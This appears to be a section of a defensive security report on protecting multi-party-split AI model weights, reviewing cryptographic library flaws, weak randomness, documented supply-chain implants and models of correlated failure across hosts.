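Many companies use threshold signatures to protect cryptocurrency, so these signatures provide more evidence of how flaws spread between products. Several parties hold shares of a signing key and produce signatures together without assembling the key. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presented three attacks, together known as TSSHOCK, and listed nine affected implementations. In eight of these implementations, a single malicious party could recover the whole key after one or two signatures. Recovering the key in the ninth took two malicious parties.

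Copied code accounts for five of the nine. Verichains, the security company behind the research, explains that Multichain, THORChain, Threshold Network and Swingby used modified versions of tss-lib, a library from the cryptocurrency company Binance. Before hashing a list of numbers, the library joined them into one string, separated by dollar signs. Different lists could therefore produce the same string, which a dishonest party could exploit to forge a proof that its numbers were valid.

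The other four were separate libraries. Taurus's library had the same ambiguity as tss-lib, while those from Axelar, ING Bank and ZenGo shared a different mistake. The protocol requires a party to answer a yes-or-no challenge many times, with at least 80 recommended, so that a cheat cannot pass by luck. These three libraries instead used a single challenge chosen from a huge number of possibilities. That shortcut is safe in a well-known proof that uses a different kind of arithmetic, but not in this protocol.

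A builder could thus have avoided tss-lib, chosen two of those three libraries from different organisations and still had the same flaw in both. Programmers who read the same papers and know the same shortcuts can make the same mistake without sharing any code. But the forgery that worked on tss-lib differed from the one that worked on the Axelar, ING and ZenGo libraries, so mixing the two groups would have forced an attacker to prepare two attacks.

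BitForge, an attack that the company Fireblocks disclosed in August 2023, targeted the same family of protocols by bypassing the proof that an encrypted number lies within the allowed range. Verichains expected the attack to affect most implementations of protocols by Gennaro and Goldfeder, the cryptographers whose papers most of these products follow. This estimate suggests that the cause lay more in the common design than in one company's code. Switching to the main alternative, oblivious transfer, did not solve the problem, because Fordefi's *Devious Transfer* describes two flaws that exposed keys in libraries based on it.

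Audits did not prevent the spread. The company Kudelski Security reported tss-lib's ambiguous encoding in 2019 but rated it low severity, and the developers' fix was inadequate. Its auditors later found the problem again in a modified copy of the library. Kudelski Security's *Multiple CVEs in threshold cryptography implementations* (2023) disclosed it along with three others, one of which let a dishonest party reuse an old proof because the code did not tie each proof to a session. According to Verichains, Kudelski Security had also audited the ING, ZenGo and THORChain code. An inventory should therefore record who audited each library, since the same auditor may miss the same flaws in two libraries.

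THORChain halted its network in March 2023 after receiving a working TSSHOCK attack from researchers. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* (2026) reports that attackers took about $10.7 million from one of THORChain's vaults in May 2026 by exploiting another flawed implementation of a threshold-signature protocol.

These cases apply only partly to model weights. A signing key is only 32 bytes, so a small leak in each signature soon reveals all of it, whereas the same leak would take far longer to reveal a 56-gigabyte share. Many systems for running models also lack the proofs that TSSHOCK forged, because they assume honest behaviour. The pattern of copied code and repeated shortcuts does carry over, as does the danger to any short secret that protects a long one. An assessor can compare a library with the bug tracker that zkSecurity's *New on mpcsec.org* announced in June 2026, which links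 real MPC bugs to the general mistakes behind them.

### Predictable random numbers

The most important short secret is often a seed. Computers usually make large amounts of random-looking data with a generator that stretches a short seed into a long stream. Anyone with the same seed and generator can reproduce the stream.

Suppose the owner's software creates share A from a seed and computes share B as the weight minus share A. If the seed is 256 random bits, nobody can guess it. But if the software uses the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds. An attacker who has share B can generate share A for each one and add it to share B to get a candidate for the weight.

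The attacker can easily recognise the right seed because weights are small numbers. A wrong seed gives sums spread over the full 64-bit range, so the chance that a given sum falls among the million or so plausible values for a weight is about one in 18 trillion. A single weight is therefore nearly always enough to pick out the right seed from the 86,400, and a second removes any real doubt. The attacker can then compute every other weight without contacting host A. One share is now enough to break the 2-of-2 scheme, although neither host has made a mistake.

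Some systems use seeds to save space. Host A could store a 32-byte seed and regenerate its 56-gigabyte share when needed. This is reasonable with a good generator, but storing only the seed makes theft much easier, because an attack like Skyfall, which reads only a processor's registers, could take the whole seed.

Several machines produce random material for the hosts, and each creates a different risk.

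| Random material | Where it comes from | What an attacker at one host gains by predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| The shares themselves | The machine that splits the weights | The missing share, and so the weights |
| Triples and masks | The dealer, or the hosts together | The values behind masked messages, including weights |
| Common seeds | Two or more hosts | The masks that should be hidden from the attacker's host |
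| Numbers for replacing shares | Usually the hosts | A way to update an old stolen share to the current one |

The most sensitive machine is the one that splits the weights, because it sees the whole model and every share. An attacker who controls it does not need to compromise any host, so the inventory should list it as a single component whose compromise exposes the whole model. Keeping it offline and erasing its seeds afterwards reduces the opportunity for theft, but does not fix shares it made with a weak random number generator. If the owner later discovers this weakness, new shares protect the weights only if nobody has kept a copy of the old ones.

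Many protocols for three or four parties use shared seeds. The protocols that Brüggemann and Schneider studied assume that each group of hosts has its own secret key, which lets the group produce the same random numbers without exchanging messages. In Trident, each of the three main hosts lacks one of the three masks on a value. If a host obtains the key for that mask, it can remove all three. Host owners should therefore ask who creates each key. If one host creates it alone, a bad generator on that host weakens the protection for the whole group. Hosts that start from copies of the same virtual machine image can also produce identical keys if the image includes the generator's saved state.

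Reusing good random numbers is dangerous too. Ma and colleagues explain that if two secret values have the same mask, anyone can subtract the masked values to get the difference between the secrets. With a mask of 100, for example, the secrets 5 and 9 become 105 and 109, which still differ by 4. FuseFSS uses a new mask for every value, but a host could still reuse masks by accident if it restored a backup containing ones it had already used. The host should delete such masks from restored systems and obtain new ones.

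Ordinary tests rarely find these faults, because the masks cancel out, leaving the model's answers correct even if every mask is zero. MP-SPDZ's developers fixed a bug that made every 64th random bit zero, which they discovered only when it disrupted the starting values of machine-learning models. They also fixed a routine that always produced zeros instead of random bits, another that produced all-zero encryption keys, and a counting mistake that could have led to reuse. These were all coding flaws, so a second implementation might have avoided them, but only if it generated the random numbers itself.

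The processor can also supply faulty random numbers. In 2025 AMD disclosed a problem with RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random seeds. On Zen 5 processors, its 16-bit and 32-bit forms could return zero too often while reporting success. Software that mixes several sources of randomness is less exposed than software that relies on RDSEED alone. Programs in an enclave have fewer sources to mix because they cannot trust random data from the hypervisor. Using Intel at one host and AMD at another does not help if the splitting machine has the faulty processor, because that machine generates the shares for both.

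A more effective safeguard is to combine random numbers from two different machines. If one supplies 201 and the other 90, the owner can use their sum modulo 256, which is 35, as the first share. An attacker who can predict the 201 still knows nothing about the sum, as long as the 90 is random and independent. Vogl describes the general idea as a robust combiner, which remains secure if just one of its parts does. Combining random numbers this way takes much less work than writing a second library.

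### Two implementations or one verified library

A second implementation protects against an attacker taking over every host by exploiting a single flaw. The number of implementations needed depends on the threshold. With 3-of-3 sharing, two are enough to ensure that no single library is present at every host. With 2-of-3 sharing, the builder would need three, because with only two, at least two of the three hosts would use the same one.

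A second implementation gives less protection against an attacker who already controls one host and wants to learn the other hosts' secrets from their messages. This attacker needs a flaw only in the code another host runs, so adding a weaker library could make the attack easier.

Programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes, so two implementations give less protection than they would if their bugs were independent. Two of three SPDZ libraries leaked the same key, three signature libraries took the same unsafe shortcut, and three code bases included the flawed checks of Fantastic Four. But many of MP-SPDZ's bugs came from details of its own program structure, which another team would be unlikely to reproduce.

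The alternative is one small, formally verified library. A mathematical proof can rule out classes of coding flaw, such as memory overflows, at every host. Firefox already uses verified code for some of its encryption, but those functions are small and seldom change. A library for running language models on GPUs is larger and changes with each new optimisation.

If a proof shows only that the code follows a published protocol, the code will still have any flaws in that protocol. A proof that the code keeps the weights secret is more ambitious and more useful. Brüggemann and Schneider trace their discovery to discussions about making existing security proofs more formal, which is good evidence that such work can find protocol flaws that years of use have missed. Even a proof of secrecy depends on assumptions about the processor, the random numbers and the number of malicious hosts. It does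 not protect a host that installs a malicious release instead of the verified code.

Most builders would do better to start with one small, carefully checked library. Verification can start with the code that reads incoming messages, generates random numbers and decides what leaves the host, because mistakes there are most likely to expose a share. Ma and colleagues move towards this by using one compiler to generate many nonlinear routines. Reviewers can then concentrate on the compiler, although an error in it could affect every routine.

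A second implementation makes sense once the protocol is stable and a separate team can write it from a full specification. Until then, a simpler version can still be useful for testing. Running the same inputs through both implementations reveals wrong results but not weak random numbers, which need separate tests.

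## Judging the risk of supply-chain implants

Someone who inserts an implant chooses which product carries it, which customers receive it and when it acts, whereas an accidental flaw has no chosen targets and can be used by anyone who finds it. In the MIT lecture *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Cox (2026) defines a supply-chain attack as a malicious change to trusted software before delivery. The host itself installs the altered product, often after checking a valid signature, so closed networks and strong passwords do not keep it out.

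An implant can also be very small. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* discusses a US Air Force review of the Multics operating system. The reviewers' 1974 report described a hidden "trap door" in an ordinary system function. Given one very unlikely input, the function would let a program read or change any part of the kernel's memory. Testers would almost never try that input by chance, so the function would appear to work correctly.

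### What an implant needs to take the weights

To steal the model, an attacker has to get implants into *k* hosts, reach each host's share from the implant, and send the shares out. An implant in the MPC library has direct access to the share, but one in a network monitoring program may run on a different machine and give the attacker only a starting point inside the host's network.

A large share is easier to steal than its size suggests. At 3.6 kilobytes a second, an implant could send out a 56-gigabyte share in six months, and the traffic might go unnoticed on a busy host. If the hosts replace their shares with new random ones every week, the attacker has to copy *k* complete shares within the same week. That takes about 93 kilobytes a second from each host, which is harder to hide but still modest for a data centre.

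Staff monitoring the network cannot recognise a stolen share by its content, because the protocol's own messages also look random. But they can limit which addresses each server may contact, and the best-known case of a tampered update shows that this helps.

### Hardware intercepted in transit

The best evidence of hardware implants comes from internal US National Security Agency (NSA) documents that journalists published from 2013. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a staff newsletter, describes how employees diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location. They opened the packages, installed beacons that would later contact the agency, and sent the equipment on to the customer.

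One such device went to Syria's state telecommunications company. Its beacon made contact only after several months. The agency then discovered that the device also gave it access to a mobile phone network, which it had not known about when it chose the target. It collected call records from that network.

Schneier's *IRONCHEF* reproduces a page from an NSA catalogue about an implant for a particular HP ProLiant server. The implant combined software with hardware on the server board that had a two-way radio. If the host removed the software, the agency could use the hardware to get back in. Reinstalling the operating system would therefore not have been enough to keep the agency out, and data sent by radio would not have appeared in the host's network records.

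The number of intercepted shipments is unknown. The German magazine *Der Spiegel*, quoted in MacDailyNews (2013), reported that the NSA expected to have broken into about 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, but reached most of them over the internet. The public learned of the practice from leaked documents about three and a half years after the newsletter, rather than from a customer who had found an implant. *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) reports that *Der Spiegel* saw no sign that the manufacturers had helped or even known. A manufacturer's honest assurance is therefore weak evidence that nobody altered a server after it left the factory.

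Interception works on one delivery at a time, so to take the weights this way, an attacker has to identify and divert equipment for *k* hosts. This is much easier if the owner orders all the servers together and sends them on to the hosts.

### A tampered vendor update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack on SolarWinds to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

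According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers put a program into the automated system that builds Orion from source code. This program added malicious code during each build but left the stored source code unchanged, so a reviewer who read all of it would not have found the attack. SolarWinds then signed the result and delivered it as a normal update.

The attackers had been in SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into a build. The malicious versions came out between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* explains that the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November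 2020, about eight months after the first malicious release, and later traced it to Orion.

Using the implant against so few customers probably helped it stay hidden. An attacker who wanted one model would need to activate an implant at only two or three hosts, and possibly none of them would be a security company.

Customers who installed the update on servers without internet access were safe from this attack because the malicious code could not contact the attackers. A share holder can get much of the same protection by letting its servers contact only the other hosts and a few necessary services. The rule also has to cover update and monitoring servers, since an implant could use them to relay data.

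### A compromised maintainer role

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor who used the name Jia Tan and sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over some of the work. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a back door.

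The target was OpenSSH, the program through which administrators log in to servers. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it to work with another system library, which loaded XZ. Once inside OpenSSH, the back door checked login attempts for a particular key and ran whatever commands came with it. Attackers without that key could not have used the back door, whereas anyone can exploit an ordinary flaw.

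Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was not in the public code repository, only in the release archive, the package of source code that distributions download. The signature on that archive was genuine. Collin said in a statement on Openwall (2024), a security mailing list, that Jia Tan had created and signed the archive.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the back door because logins had become slow. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the cause 33 days after the library's release. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions, and nobody has reported an attack that used it.

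### Packages used in AI systems

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed the warning that the second version ran a program to steal credentials every time Python started, even if nobody on the machine was using LiteLLM.

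The attackers reached LiteLLM through other projects' tools. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* reports that an automated program stole an access token from Trivy, a security scanner, on 28 February. Trivy's maker, Aqua, repaired the visible damage but did not remove all of the attackers' access. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* dates the tampering with Trivy to 19 March and with tools from Checkmarx, another security company, to 23 March. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their software, and the attackers obtained the token they needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM through the scanner.

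NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* puts normal downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day. At an even rate, that would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours, but this figure includes older versions and repeated downloads by the same automated systems, so the number of infected machines was probably much smaller.

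A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's computer, 69 minutes after the first upload. TeamPCP then used stolen accounts to close the public warning as if it needed no action.

A host might well install a package like LiteLLM, which is not an MPC library, on the server that passes users' requests to the model. The LiteLLM malware looked for credentials, not weights, but if it stole administrators' credentials at *k* hosts, the attackers could use them to steal the shares later, even after everyone had removed the package. A host that finds a malicious package should therefore replace every credential the machine could read.

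### How long the implants lasted

The four cases differ most in how many machines received the implant and how long it remained secret.

| Case | Point of insertion | Who received it | Known use | How it came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interception | Equipment in transit | Selected customers; total unknown | Syrian telecommunications company, among others | Leaked documents | About three and a half years from the newsletter |
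| SolarWinds | Vendor's build system | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | A victim investigated an intrusion | About eight months |
| XZ Utils | Maintainer's release archive | Mostly test versions of Linux | None known | Slow logins | 33 days |
| LiteLLM | Publishing account | Unknown | Theft of credentials; number of victims unknown | The malware crashed a computer | 69 minutes |

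These times may not be typical, because the table includes only implants that someone found. Side effects of the attackers' code exposed both XZ and LiteLLM, and a more careful attacker might have avoided those side effects. Cox ends the 2026 lecture by asking where the next XZ attack is and whether everyone has already missed it.

The cases are good evidence that capable attackers can place implants in widely used products. None was a theft of model weights, and the known victims do not show whether anyone has tried to compromise several share holders at once.

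### Two disputed allegations

Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* (2018) reported that Chinese spies had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon, by having tiny chips added to Supermicro server boards. If true, this would be the most serious kind of implant for share holders, because a chip added during manufacture can reach several hosts even if they order their hardware separately.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. Krebs (2018) noted that the companies' statements left them little room to change their position later, while Bloomberg cited six current and former national security officials. Supermicro (2021) quotes the heads of the Department of Homeland Security and US national intelligence as saying they had seen no evidence for the report. The NSA said it was "befuddled". Supermicro also hired an outside firm, which found no malicious chips.

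Bloomberg did not retract the story. Its follow-up, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), made broader claims about Supermicro. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found malicious start-up code in thousands of its servers, and that in 2014 Intel had traced a breach to a firmware update from Supermicro's website. Intel confirmed a problem with non-Intel software on two of its systems but said it had lost no data. The NSA could not confirm the Pentagon incident.

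This time some sources gave their names. Mukul Kumar, formerly of the chip designer Altera, described an official warning about an added chip. Mike Janke, an adviser to two security companies, said the companies had confirmed such chips on boards they examined for the government. Both men were passing on what others had told them. Robertson and Riley acknowledge that no customer has said it found such a chip, but they point out that Supermicro did not answer a question about who had chosen the boards for its outside investigation.

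Schneier (2018) considered the attack plausible in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, but did not believe Bloomberg's report, because with chips on so many boards, someone would have published a photograph of one by then. Hackett (2021) made a similar objection more than two years later in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*. Nobody has since produced a board for public examination. An assessor should not use the story to estimate how often such implants occur, or treat another brand of board as safe because Bloomberg did not name it.

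In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. According to the translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also cited US lawmakers' demands for tracking in exported chips, which heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links to a May 2025 bill.

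Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone control or access them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that they should not have any. The regulator presented no chip or test result that others could check, and a proposal to require tracking is not evidence that existing chips contain it. But Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in the denial, and a buyer has no practical way to verify it.

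The risk would also depend on what the back door could do. A remote shutdown could stop the service at every host with the affected chips but would not reveal the weights. To obtain a share, an attacker would need a back door that could read the GPU's memory.

### A change inside the chip

A buyer who examines a suspicious chip in a laboratory may still not see what is wrong with it. Chip makers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing only the dopants, without adding a transistor or moving a wire.

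One of the researchers' examples was a change to the random number generator in Intel's processors. The change fixed most of the generator's internal values, so an attacker who knew them had to guess only 32 bits instead of 128, which a computer can do quickly. The output still passed the generator's built-in test and standard tests of randomness.

If the machine that splits the weights had such a processor and took its seed only from this generator, an attacker could work out the missing share from a single stolen one. The implant would not have to reach *k* hosts or send anything out. Combining random numbers from two unrelated machines would prevent this attack.

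A year later, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara and colleagues showed how to detect these changes. They removed the upper layers of a test chip and told the dopants apart with an electron microscope. This needed up to 16 times as many images as checking a layer of wiring, and it destroyed the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with the original designs and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes to the layout. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features.

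These methods suit a chip designer who wants to check a factory's work. A share holder does not have Intel's or Nvidia's design files to compare with the images, and cannot use a processor after examining it this way. Testing a sample is also weak evidence about the rest of a delivery if an attacker has altered only a few chips.

### Where separate suppliers help

In the earlier comparison of three hosts, an implant in one intercepted server exposes one share. An implant that Nvidia unknowingly ships to all its customers exposes the shares at A and B, which is enough to defeat 2-of-3 sharing. If each host used a different maker's GPUs, the same implant would expose only one share.

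Separate suppliers do not help when the implant is in something they all use. Suppose A had run Debian and B had run Fedora, both with the altered XZ package. The two distributions have separate staff, servers and signing keys, but both would have delivered the back door. Using an Intel processor at one host and an AMD processor at the other would not have helped either, because the back door worked on both.

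Arch Linux and Gentoo had not linked OpenSSH to the library that loaded XZ, so the back door could not reach their login program. This small technical difference would have mattered more than the choice of supplier, but a purchasing department would have had no reason to ask about it. An assessor can find such links by listing the libraries that each exposed program loads, directly or through other libraries.

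The same search should extend to the tools that suppliers use. TeamPCP's route to LiteLLM began with a scanner that might not appear in any host's inventory. Two MPC libraries from different teams could likewise depend on the same compiler, automated build service or package store. For hardware, the search should cover who makes the parts. Nvidia and AMD compete, but both rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their leading AI chips. Someone at TSMC who wanted to compromise both would still have to alter two different designs.

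### Matching defences to the point of insertion

A defence that works at one point of insertion may do nothing at another.

| Defence | Equipment in transit | Vendor's build system | Open-source release or package | Chip manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate purchasing | Forces the attacker to find each delivery | Helps if the hosts use different vendors | No help if the products contain the same package | Helps if the chips differ |
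| Inspection | Can find added parts | Source review misses code added during the build | May miss code outside the repository | Very costly, and destroys the chip |
| Reproducible builds | No help | Can expose the change | Can expose an archive that differs from its source | No help |
| Delayed updates | No help | Only if someone finds the implant during the delay | Same condition | No help |

Separate purchasing works best if the attacker cannot tell which delivery is for a share holder. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) describes one manufacturer's attempt to hide where its equipment was going. A host can also buy ordinary stock through a reseller or collect the equipment itself. Neither precaution protects against an implant already present in every unit.

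Comparing a server's boards on arrival with a reference board from another source is a reasonable check for added components, such as the one in the NSA's catalogue. Staff need to examine every server that will hold a share. If an attacker has altered one server in a hundred, inspecting ten at random gives only a 10% chance of finding it. Altered firmware requires a separate check, because the board will look the same.

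A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent builders can then compare their results. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried this comparison on XZ, building it once from Jia Tan's archive and once from the public repository.

The first comparison found no difference because the malicious script activated the back door only when it detected a build for Debian, Fedora or a similar system, and Malka was using NixOS. After Malka imitated the expected conditions, the file built from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger than the one built from the repository. Hosts should therefore compare the exact builds they intend to install. Even then, the method would have missed a back door whose code was entirely in the repository, because both builds would have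 contained it. A compromised compiler used for both builds could also hide the difference.

For the shared MPC library L, each host could build its own copy from source and compare its hash with the others'. If an attacker had tampered with one host's build system, that host's hash would differ. SolarWinds adopted a similar arrangement after the attack, with three build environments and separate credentials for each. The hosts would still have to trust L's source code and the build tools they share. Hosts usually cannot do the same for boot firmware or GPU firmware, because the vendors do not publish all the code.

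Delaying updates by one day would have kept the malicious LiteLLM versions off a host. Pinning every package to an exact version would also have worked. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats the developers' statement that their official container image was unaffected for this reason. A 30-day delay would have been three days too short to avoid the XZ backdoor, although a host on a stable Linux release would probably not have received it anyway. Avoiding the SolarWinds compromise would have required a delay of about eight months, leaving known flaws unpatched all that time.

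Waiting also depends on other people to install the update first and notice a problem. They are unlikely to notice an implant that stays inactive everywhere except on the share holders' servers.

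## Estimating the chance that enough hosts fall together

An owner who knows what the hosts share must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to pay for a third host or a second MPC library. Both decisions need at least a rough estimate of the chance that an attacker obtains *k* shares. Similarly, engineers have long estimated the chance that backup equipment will all fail at once, and they later did the same for backup software.

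### The beta-factor model

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given host within some period, such as a year. The model attributes a fraction β of that chance to causes that compromise every host at once, and the rest to causes that affect each host separately.

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and β is 0.2. The chance of a common cause is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and each host has a separate chance of 0.08. With 2-of-2 sharing, the attacker gets both shares through the common cause or, if there is none, by compromising both hosts separately:

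0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08² = 0.026.

With 3-of-3 sharing, the separate part is 0.08³, which is only 0.0005, and the total is about 0.021. With 2-of-3 sharing, the attacker can take any of three pairs of hosts, or all three hosts. The separate part rises to 0.018 and the total to about 0.038. (A host's own total comes to 9.8% rather than exactly 10%, because both kinds of cause can occur in the same year. The difference is too small to matter.)

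The table gives the chance of losing the weights for other values of β, with *p* still at 0.1.

| β | 2-of-2 | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the hosts have nothing in common, going from 2-of-2 to 3-of-3 makes theft ten times less likely. If β is 0.2, the third host reduces the chance of theft by only about a fifth, because adding hosts doesn't reduce the 2% chance that a common cause compromises them all. Keeping two hosts and halving β to 0.1 would lower the chance of theft to 1.8%, which is better than adding a third host with the same shared parts.

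In the model, a common cause hits every host, but many shared parts are present at only some of them. In the earlier comparison, hosts A and B both have Nvidia GPUs and host C does not. An additional 2% chance of a flaw that exposes only A and B would add nearly two percentage points to the total under 2-of-3 sharing. Under 3-of-3 sharing, the attacker must also compromise C separately, so the flaw would add only about 0.02 × 0.08, or 0.16 of a percentage point. A careful estimate therefore needs a separate figure for each important cut set, and a single β is only a first approximation.

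### Where the inputs come from

The values of 0.1 and 0.2 are illustrative. There is no long record of attacks on share holders to calculate real values from, so an assessor has to estimate them from the inventory.

Starting with the common causes is easier than starting with β. For each component that all the hosts share, the assessor estimates the chance that an attacker will have a usable flaw in it during the year and be able to reach it at every host. Suppose the estimates are 1% for the MPC library L, 0.5% for the boot firmware code EDK II and 0.5% for a contractor who maintains all the hosts, which gives a total of about 2%. If the assessor puts the total chance for each host at 10%, β is 0.2.

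Each of these figures is a judgement. A component's history of serious flaws and evidence about who can send it data both help, but two reasonable assessors could still differ by a factor of ten, so it is better to work with a range. If the figure for L could be from 0.3% to 3%, the common part lies between 1.3% and 4%. An owner who would accept 1.3% but not 4% should look more closely at L before paying for anything else.

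β can rise even as a design gets safer, so a low β is not a goal in itself. Suppose each host improves its own security and its separate chance of compromise falls from 8% to 2%, while the common part stays at 2%. β rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the chance of losing both shares under 2-of-2 falls from 2.6% to 2.0%. An assessor choosing between two designs should compare the product β*p*, which is the chance of a common cause, along with the total.

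The estimate also needs a stated period. If the chance of a common cause is 2% a year and nothing changes, it is almost 6% over three years.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Setting β for the library to zero is usually wrong, even if two hosts run MPC libraries from different teams that never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

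They imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification. For each input *x*, some proportion θ(*x*) of these people would write a version that fails on it. This proportion measures how difficult the input is. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A version chosen at random, running on an input chosen at random, fails with a chance equal to the average of θ, written E[θ].
2. For one particular input, two versions chosen separately both fail with chance θ(*x*)².
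3. Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of these squares, E[θ²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

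The same calculation applies to attacks if "input" means an attempted attack and "fails" means that the attack succeeds. Suppose a tenth of attacks each have a 0.2 chance of working on a randomly chosen version, and the rest never work. The average chance of success is 0.02. If successes against two versions were independent, the chance of both would be 0.02², or 0.0004. The actual chance is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, ten times as high. An attack that has worked on the first version must belong to the tenth that can work, so it has a 20% chance of working on the second.

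A second version still reduces the joint chance by a factor of five, from the 0.02 it would be if both hosts ran the same version. A third version reduces it by another factor of five, to 0.0008. In the beta-factor model, extra hosts soon stop helping. This example is more optimistic because it includes no attack that is certain to work on every version, such as an attack on a flaw in the protocol itself.

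Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method of development. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that when the methods differ, for example in programming language or testing technique, joint failure is not inevitably more likely than under independence.

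Suppose two libraries are each open to a tenth of attacks, and each of those attacks has a 0.2 chance of success, as before. If the same tenth threatens both libraries, the chance that an attack compromises both is 0.004. If half of each tenth overlaps, the chance is 0.002. With no overlap it is zero, which is lower than the 0.0004 that independence predicts. A builder who wants to reduce the overlap has to choose methods that prevent different mistakes. If the two teams read the same papers and use the same programming language, their libraries will be closer to full overlap.

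### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the time, some engineers argued that several versions of a program could make up for checking each one less, and a few aircraft and railway safety systems already relied on two versions.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had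 already undergone several million tests.

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

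Programs from different universities shared failures, so these were not a result of one group's teaching. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program.

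The same counts can be used to measure how much a second version helps. On average, a version failed about 702 of the million tests. Two versions chosen at random both failed on the same test about 13 times, so requiring both to fail made failure about 54 times rarer. Squaring the average failure rate gives only 0.5 joint failures per million tests. The difference between 0.5 and 13 is the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

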